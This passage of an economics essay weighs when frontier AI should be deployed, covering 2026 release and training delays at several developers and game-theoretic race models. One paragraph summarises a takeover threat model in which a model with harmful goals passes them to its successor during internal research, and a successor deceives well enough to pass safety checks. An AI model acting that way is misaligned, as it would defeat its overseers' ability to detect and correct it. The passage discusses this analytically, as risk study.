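So much of the dispute depends on σ, and a developer may learn its value from experience before anyone else does. If the developer's researchers have excellent AI assistants and still spend their days waiting for experiments, a few more chips for research may be valuable, but using all of them to run more assistants would be a waste.

The developer's choice also depends on its share of the gains. Erdil and Barnett argue that companies capture little of the value of their research, which is a reason to sell ordinary automation instead. An AI developer may capture more than most companies if it keeps its methods secret and stays ahead. Governments may also care about things that output doesn't measure. A government that feared an enemy's hackers might prefer better cybersecurity research to cheaper office work, even if the office work were worth more money.

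### What developers held back in 2026

The longest delay that year was probably to the general release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic staff began using a first version on February 24, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project. In April the company decided not to release Mythos Preview generally, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*. In June it released Fable 5 but still let only trusted organisations use Mythos, the version without Fable's safeguards.

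OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 at the US government's request, and said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The delay is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would have chosen for commercial reasons.

Google's delay was much shorter. The company announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 as its strongest model, with leading abilities in cybersecurity, and gave it first to selected cybersecurity defenders (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). It opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers 13 days later, on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). In the 20-week example, a developer that waited 13 days would lose about 9% of the premium period.

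On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several more delays. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers should slow down enough to proceed safely. The measures affect different stages of a model's life:

- **Release.** Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests.
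- **Internal use.** It delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models.
- **Training.** It has put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

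News reports have confused these measures. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on the release pause but also treats the six weeks as a delay to release. The passage that *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces from the essay is clearly about pretraining. A six-week delay to release would give the developer six fewer weeks to sell a finished model. A delay to pretraining affects a model that doesn't exist yet, so the developer may be able to make up some of the time.

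Amodei calls a six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project's model estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. Both views could be right if the next model appears six weeks late but continued research keeps later models nearly on schedule.

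A wait before internal research use can have a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. Lifland gives these median estimates, which are very uncertain:

| Wait before each new model can help with AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
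| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei proposes legislating the longer wait, while Anthropic is trying only the shorter one. The estimate for a wait of 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to models, which Lifland calls generous. A developer that could use small improvements immediately would lose less time.

Some readers doubt that the training delay is much of a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Checking this would require comparing the company's use of compute with its earlier plans, which outsiders can't see. Moving staff may be a bigger sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already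 moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect the delays to ruin the business. The rise doesn't show they expected the delays to be profitable, since the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and other news could have moved them.

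### How a delayed release can do harm

Delaying release gives the public more time before it has to deal with a new model, but less experience of what AI can do. The AI Futures Project's post on public deployment argues that delay can do more harm than good. While a company withholds a model, its staff can use it to build a better one. Regulators, employers and outside researchers see only older systems, so the next release may surprise them more. Meanwhile, only a few people can use the most powerful AI.

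The post is mainly about the danger that an AI system, or a small group using one, could take control of a country or the world. Checks before public release may come too late to prevent this. If a model with harmful goals does the research for its successor, it could pass those goals on before the public has used either model. The successor might also deceive well enough to pass the checks. On this argument, letting a model do AI research deserves more caution than selling it.

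The gap between a developer's internal models and its public ones can grow even if release delays stay the same. If AI doubled the speed of research, a four-month delay would leave the public as far behind as an eight-month delay does at today's speed. An insurer planning next year's staffing would then be judging AI by a model well behind the developer's latest.

Misuse is the most obvious objection to early release. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The effect over one to five years is less clear, because people who have used gradually better models may be better at defending themselves than people who suddenly face a much stronger one. The post says faster AI research by rivals is perhaps the biggest downside of release, but tentatively judges that the benefits are larger.

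Giving a model to selected outsiders first is a compromise. Google gave cybersecurity defenders 13 days with a model so they could find and fix flaws before attackers could use it. That seems worth a short delay if the defenders can fix the flaws in that time. But early access does little to prepare everyone else. A claims handler deciding whether to retrain, for example, learns nothing from a model that only security teams can use. The case for early access also gets weaker as the delay gets longer.

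The post recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It recommends that companies release models that can do most or all of AI research before using them for that research. Anthropic's November measures only partly fit this advice, because the 14-day wait delays internal research use but the pause on general release has no fixed end. If Anthropic's researchers can use a new model two weeks after training and the public gets it after ten, the researchers have an eight-week head start.

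Laws can widen the gap in the same way. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model to the public. If a developer can use the model internally while it prepares the assessment, the rule delays everyone else's access but not its own. Amodei's proposal would also require assessments before internal deployment and at the start of training, and would let the government block either step.

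## Rival developers, shared risk and the cost of waiting

Rival developers watch each other and can bring their release dates forward. A developer that expects a six-week delay to shorten its premium period by 30% is assuming that its rivals will keep to their plans. A bad enough accident at one company would also hurt the others, so a developer that waits is still exposed to the risks its rivals take.

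### How pre-emption works

Suppose two developers, A and B, have models so alike that either both are safe or neither is. The market is worth $100 billion in profit. Deploying today carries a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the whole market, and a year of safety work would cut that to 5%. If both deploy at the same time, they split the market. If one goes first, it keeps 80%. Their expected profits, in billions of dollars, are:

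| | B deploys now | B waits a year |
|---|---|---|
| A deploys now | A 40, B 40 | A 64, B 16 |
| A waits a year | A 16, B 64 | A 47.5, B 47.5 |

If B waits, A earns $64 billion by deploying now and $47.5 billion by waiting. If B deploys now, A earns $40 billion by deploying too and $16 billion by waiting. So A should deploy now whatever B does, and the same goes for B. They end up with $40 billion each, although each would have earned $47.5 billion if both had waited.

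A promise to wait doesn't solve this unless somebody can enforce it. Suppose both developers plan to deploy in month 12, the risk falls by 1.25 percentage points a month, and a lead of even one month wins 80% of the market. By moving to month 11, B lowers its chance of success from 95% to 93.75% but raises its expected profit from $47.5 billion to $75 billion. A's best reply is to move to month 10, and the two keep choosing earlier dates until both deploy today.

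The size of the first mover's advantage matters a lot. If the first to deploy kept only 55% of the market, A would earn $44 billion by breaking the agreement, less than the $47.5 billion from keeping it. But if A expected B to deploy now, A would deploy now too, because it would earn $40 billion instead of the $36 billion left for a latecomer. It would then be stable for both developers to wait or for both to deploy now, and the outcome would depend on what each expects the other to do.

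### Competition can also cause delay

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model these choices with two firms and two periods. Neither firm knows whether its technology is safe. A firm that deploys in the first period finds out and can withdraw an unsafe technology before the second. A firm that waits can test its technology privately, but the test may miss a danger. The technologies may share flaws because developers build them in similar ways. If both are safe, a firm that deployed first keeps more than half the market.

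To see how a race starts, suppose a safe technology earns $10 billion a period, an unsafe one costs $10 billion in damages, and each technology has a 52% chance of being unsafe. Deploying in the first period then loses $400 million on average. If tests are perfect, real use reveals nothing more, so the firms would earn most in total if both waited. But if going first secures 60% of the later market instead of 50%, the first firm earns an extra $1 billion whenever both technologies are safe.

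If the technologies always share the same flaws, both are safe 48% of the time. Going first is worth $480 million, which exceeds the $400 million loss, so both firms deploy. If their flaws are independent, both are safe only 23% of the time and going first is worth $230 million. Neither firm would deploy alone, but if its rival is deploying anyway, a firm bears only half of the first-period loss, or $200 million, so it deploys too. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

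The opposite happens when tests are poor and a rival's experience is informative. Let the chance of danger be 60%, let tests catch three quarters of unsafe technologies, and let both firms have the same flaws. The first mover keeps 55% of the later market. Expected profits are now:

| Deploying in the first period | Firm that deploys | Firm that waits | Both firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | $0.69 billion each | $1.38 billion |
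| One | $0.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $2 billion |
| Both | $1 billion each | – | $2 billion |

The firms would earn more in total if at least one deployed, because use reveals what the tests miss. But the first to deploy bears the early losses, and its rival learns the same things without them. Each firm earns more by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither deploys.

This delay is too long only in terms of the firms' profits. Choi and colleagues also find that when an accident would do great harm to society, it is best for both firms to wait, unless later benefits count for considerably more than present ones. They show that liability can align a single firm's interests with the public's. If a safe technology brings the firm $10 billion and its customers $30 billion, the firm gets a quarter of the benefit, so it should pay for a quarter of the harm. With two firms, the right liability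 still leaves an advantage to going first, so the race can continue.

### When danger gives no reason to wait

The firms in that example can wait because they can survive a rival's failure and learn from it, as can an employer that lets others try a new system first. In standard theories of investment, uncertainty therefore makes waiting more valuable. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this no longer holds when a failure would ruin everybody.

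Let V be the value of the prize, S the share of it that goes to the runner-up, and π the chance that deployment is safe. Deploying costs I, and a catastrophe costs each developer D. The developer that deploys first expects

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the one that follows expects

SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both expressions, so the size of D does not affect the comparison. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π).

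Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, has an 80% chance of being safe, and leaves the runner-up 10% of the prize. A catastrophe would cost each developer $500 billion. With a prize of $100 billion, the leader expects to lose $38 billion and the runner-up $92 billion. Each developer therefore tries to go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. This is true for any prize between about $16 billion and $153 billion, which Tan calls the "suicide region." Doubling the cost of a catastrophe raises the top of the range to $292 billion but does not change the bottom.

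Some developers have an even stronger reason to hurry because they think their own model is more likely to be safe than a rival's. If a developer puts the difference at five percentage points, going first seems to prevent an expected loss of $25 billion. This incentive grows with the size of the possible catastrophe. Two rivals can each believe that their own model is more likely to be safe, though at least one of them must be wrong.

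Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one developer holds back, its rival deploys immediately, with the same 80% chance of safety. If the rival would instead spend a year making its model 95% safe, the follower's expected loss would be $15.5 billion, compared with $38 billion from going first, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan applies the result to a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will rush, and accepts that restraint may be stable before a race begins, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025.

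But developers can slow down in the middle of a race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a firm that gets ahead of it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leader stops to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last.

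Suppose full-speed development would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, but safety research can keep up with only half that speed. Slowing to the safe speed would reduce profit growth by ten percentage points a year. Both firms would still be better off slowing down if racing would bring a risk equivalent to more than 10% a year. But each firm must also be able to observe its rival's progress. If a firm can hide new abilities until it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a firm can hide its progress, the harder it is to sustain restraint.

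Secrecy is therefore a more serious problem than the size of the danger. Rivals can learn little from a developer's public model about the one it uses internally, so a developer that wants others to slow down has good reason to let outsiders inspect its progress.

Splitting the prize more evenly would also weaken the race. In the $500 billion example, nobody would deploy at an expected loss if the runner-up got at least 48% of the prize. Developers might agree to such a split in advance, when none of them knows who will win. Tan also recommends making developers liable for unsafe deployment, but liability is a weaker deterrent if an accident would kill everyone who could sue.

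### How the number of rivals and the prize affect speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more firms, each has less to gain but puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it might as well try to win.

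More resources per firm always speed up AGI, but they also make it safer when the number of firms is below the critical size. Restricting compute could therefore backfire in a market with few firms, because they might do less safety work as well as slow down. The article suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving those that remain enough resources for both safety work and speed.

Gan (2026) tries to quantify the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period," from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their compute to use to make models more capable. Each lab devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Going slower leaves more time for safety knowledge to build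 up, but arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

How much safety must a month's delay buy before a lab accepts it? If one rule bound all three labs, a month would cost them only the interest on later profits, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A lab acting alone needs

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly interest rate, κ the importance of arriving early and π now the prize's share of the labs' total value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Interest counts three times because each lab considers only a third of the danger. The 7.5% comes from the fear of losing the prize.

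| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. Gan then used the model to estimate what a common rule would change. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule cuts it to 3.8%, a benefit that is still large but much smaller than under the original figures. The common rule maximises only the value of the labs, leaving out their customers and anyone else who might gain or suffer.

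The figure of 69 months also depends on safety knowledge growing steadily while capability research almost stops. If safety researchers need ever stronger models to study, they would learn much less during a near halt. In the calibrated model, labs would not slow down at all if safety knowledge didn't grow over time, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

The prize is the part of the model that best fits the hope that competition could slow the race. Halving the prize's share of the labs' total value cuts capability research from 50% of compute to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Making early arrival half as decisive, as might happen if customers could easily switch to an AI released later, has almost the same effect. But adding a fourth lab raises capability research to its 95% maximum. Competition for customers after the takeoff may therefore slow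 the race, even though adding competitors during the takeoff speeds it up.

One lab acting alone can achieve only part of this. If it slows down as far as the common rule would require, its rivals cut capability research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment. By that reasoning, delays like Anthropic's in 2026 are useful but can't replace a common rule.

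Safety rules that don't limit speed may also have less effect than they seem to. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan estimates that if every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the labs would race harder and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. With a common rule on speed, the same spending would reduce it to 4%.

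### How much safety a year's delay has to buy

Developers compare delay with lost profits, but society has to compare it with everything that people would gain or lose. Suppose safe deployment would bring 50 equal years of benefit, and a failure would lose them all. Waiting a year gives up one of the 50. It is worth doing only if it cuts the chance of failure by more than

1/50 = 2 percentage points

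The exact figure is slightly lower, because waiting loses a year only if deployment would have gone well. With a risk of 10% today, waiting a year is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 8.16%.

The threshold depends heavily on what a failure would destroy and on who gains. In the table, a year of ordinary life is worth as much as a year of AI's benefits, and everyone alive has 50 years left to live.

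| What counts | Cost of a year's delay, per person | Loss from a failure, per person | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to people alive today | 1 year | 50 years | 2 points |
| Benefits to 100 generations | 1 year | 5,000 years | 0.02 points |
| Benefits and lives of people alive today | 1 year | 100 years | 1 point |
| The same, but only a tenth of people get the benefits | 0.1 years | 55 years | 0.18 points |

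The years in the second row are totals for one family line. Counting future generations makes a small gain in safety worth a long wait, because a year's delay takes away one of those years, while a failure could take away all of them. If only a tenth of the population benefits, the other nine tenths lose nothing by waiting and should want any delay that makes them safer. The tenth who benefit would still prefer to go ahead much sooner.

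A delay that doesn't make deployment safer isn't justified in any row of the table. A ban without safety research only postpones the danger along with the benefits. Such a ban may still be worthwhile if society uses the time in other ways, for example to train workers for new jobs or share the gains more widely.

Even someone who cares mostly about future generations shouldn't wait for perfect safety, because another disaster could happen first. Suppose advanced AI would protect against a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If the risk from deploying it is 1% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting another year lowers that risk by about 0.1 percentage points, which is roughly the risk added by the other dangers. Waiting longer than that would increase the total risk.

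### Three views of the best timing

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive today, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. People have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence could keep their risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Taking the gamble raises life expectancy if

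(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That is true for any x below about 97%.

This compares deploying AI now with never deploying it, so it doesn't show that people should accept such a risk today. If deployment can be delayed, the benefit of waiting has to be weighed against the deaths in the meantime, about one person in 40 each year in Bostrom's model. If the risk from AI is low, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about 2.5 percentage points, close to the threshold in the 50-year example. With most of Bostrom's assumptions, the best delay is a few years at most. A long wait is unnecessary when safety improves very quickly, and adds too little safety to be worthwhile when progress is very slow.

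Bostrom finds that it is often best to reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Researchers can learn much more about safety once they can study the actual system, but they make the easiest discoveries first, so further waiting becomes less valuable. The pause would also come just when a developer has most to gain by going first. Two developers with finished systems would be in the position of A and B, so the pause would probably need an agreement that let each check the other's compliance.

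The acceptable risk also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's remaining 40, with no improvement in their quality of life, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%. The model also assumes that everybody gets the new medicine. Bostrom recognises that someone who is old or seriously ill should want an earlier launch than someone young and comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours speed.

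*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. In its model, as Bostrom summarises it, society decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but brings a constant yearly risk. The best length of time depends mainly on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

In an invented example, a year of life at today's income is worth 5 units, and every doubling of income adds 0.7. Becoming 50 times richer then adds about 3.9 units, so people should accept a risk of up to 44% for it. If even unlimited wealth would add only 1 unit, they should accept at most 17%. But if the AI also doubled their lifespans, that 17% limit would rise to 58%. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra income, which is why Jones tolerates much more risk if AI also saves lives.

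In a later paper, Jones notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person (Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). By the same valuation, a year's delay that cost each American $10,000 in income would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just 0.1 percentage points. That threshold is 25 times lower than the one in Bostrom's model, largely because Bostrom expects delay to result in deaths, while this calculation counts only lost income. The disagreement is therefore partly about how soon AI would save lives on a large scale through medicine, and whether narrower systems could do so without the danger.

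Both approaches treat deployment largely as a single decision. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) instead study how a new technology should spread when people can learn about its risks over time. According to Choi and colleagues, the best path in that study is gradual and convex, meaning adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system for handling insurance claims has a hidden flaw, which would cause a serious failure at one office in 100 each year. If 100 offices use it for a year without a failure, the chance of a flaw falls to about 8%. If 500 offices then use it for another year without one, the chance falls below 0.1%. Each safe year justifies wider use, which then provides better evidence. A ban would have given the insurers no evidence of how the system performs in real offices.

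Gradual adoption works well for mistakes that show up early and that people can reverse, but it offers little protection against a system that behaves well in 600 tests and then causes a catastrophe when it controls something more important. Bostrom's pause to study the finished system makes more sense for that kind of danger. A cautious society could do both, pausing before any deployment and then adopting the system slowly.

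### Whether lasting delay is possible

All this may not matter if nobody can stop AI from being deployed. Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* argues that physical limits and economic incentives decide which technologies people develop, and in roughly what order. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and claims that banning some technologies will "only delay the inevitable."

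The argument from competition is strongest when applied to automation. If a system can assess a $30 insurance claim for 50 cents, any insurer that refuses to use it gives its competitors an advantage. A country that forbids it faces the same pressure from other countries. The pressure also grows over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build such a system. A ban that only has to cover a few large data centres today might have to cover thousands of smaller ones in ten years. Bostrom adds that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively when it ends.

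The best reply is that delay can be useful even if the outcome is inevitable. Somebody who is certain to have an operation eventually can still gain a great deal by waiting for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's model, most of the useful waiting takes months or a few years, so a temporary pause can be worthwhile. Mechanize's claim could be right about the next century without ruling out three more years of safety research.

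The incentives can also change. A developer has less reason to rush if it must share the gains or pay for the harm it causes, and the law determines whether it must do either. Voters affect governments' incentives too. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) cites a Pew poll from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. A government that slowed AI down might therefore gain votes, at least until the public saw other countries getting richer.

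Other critics dispute that racing is in the racers' own interest. *Against racing to AGI*, a draft by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that people who favour a race underestimate its risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. If they are right, governments that understood their own interests would find it easier to agree on a delay, though each would still have to convince the others that it saw racing as a mistake.

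Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, argues that society can also influence which technologies come first (Drago, *Technocalvinism*). This could matter as much as the date of AGI. If better tests and stronger computer security arrive two years before a system that can do every job, that system may be much safer to deploy. Mechanize says it is working to fully automate the economy, so it benefits if people believe the order is already settled. But its argument still sets a standard for any proposed delay. A rule that costs every insurer $29.50 a claim will need strong public support and reliable inspections, and its supporters should have a plan for using the time.
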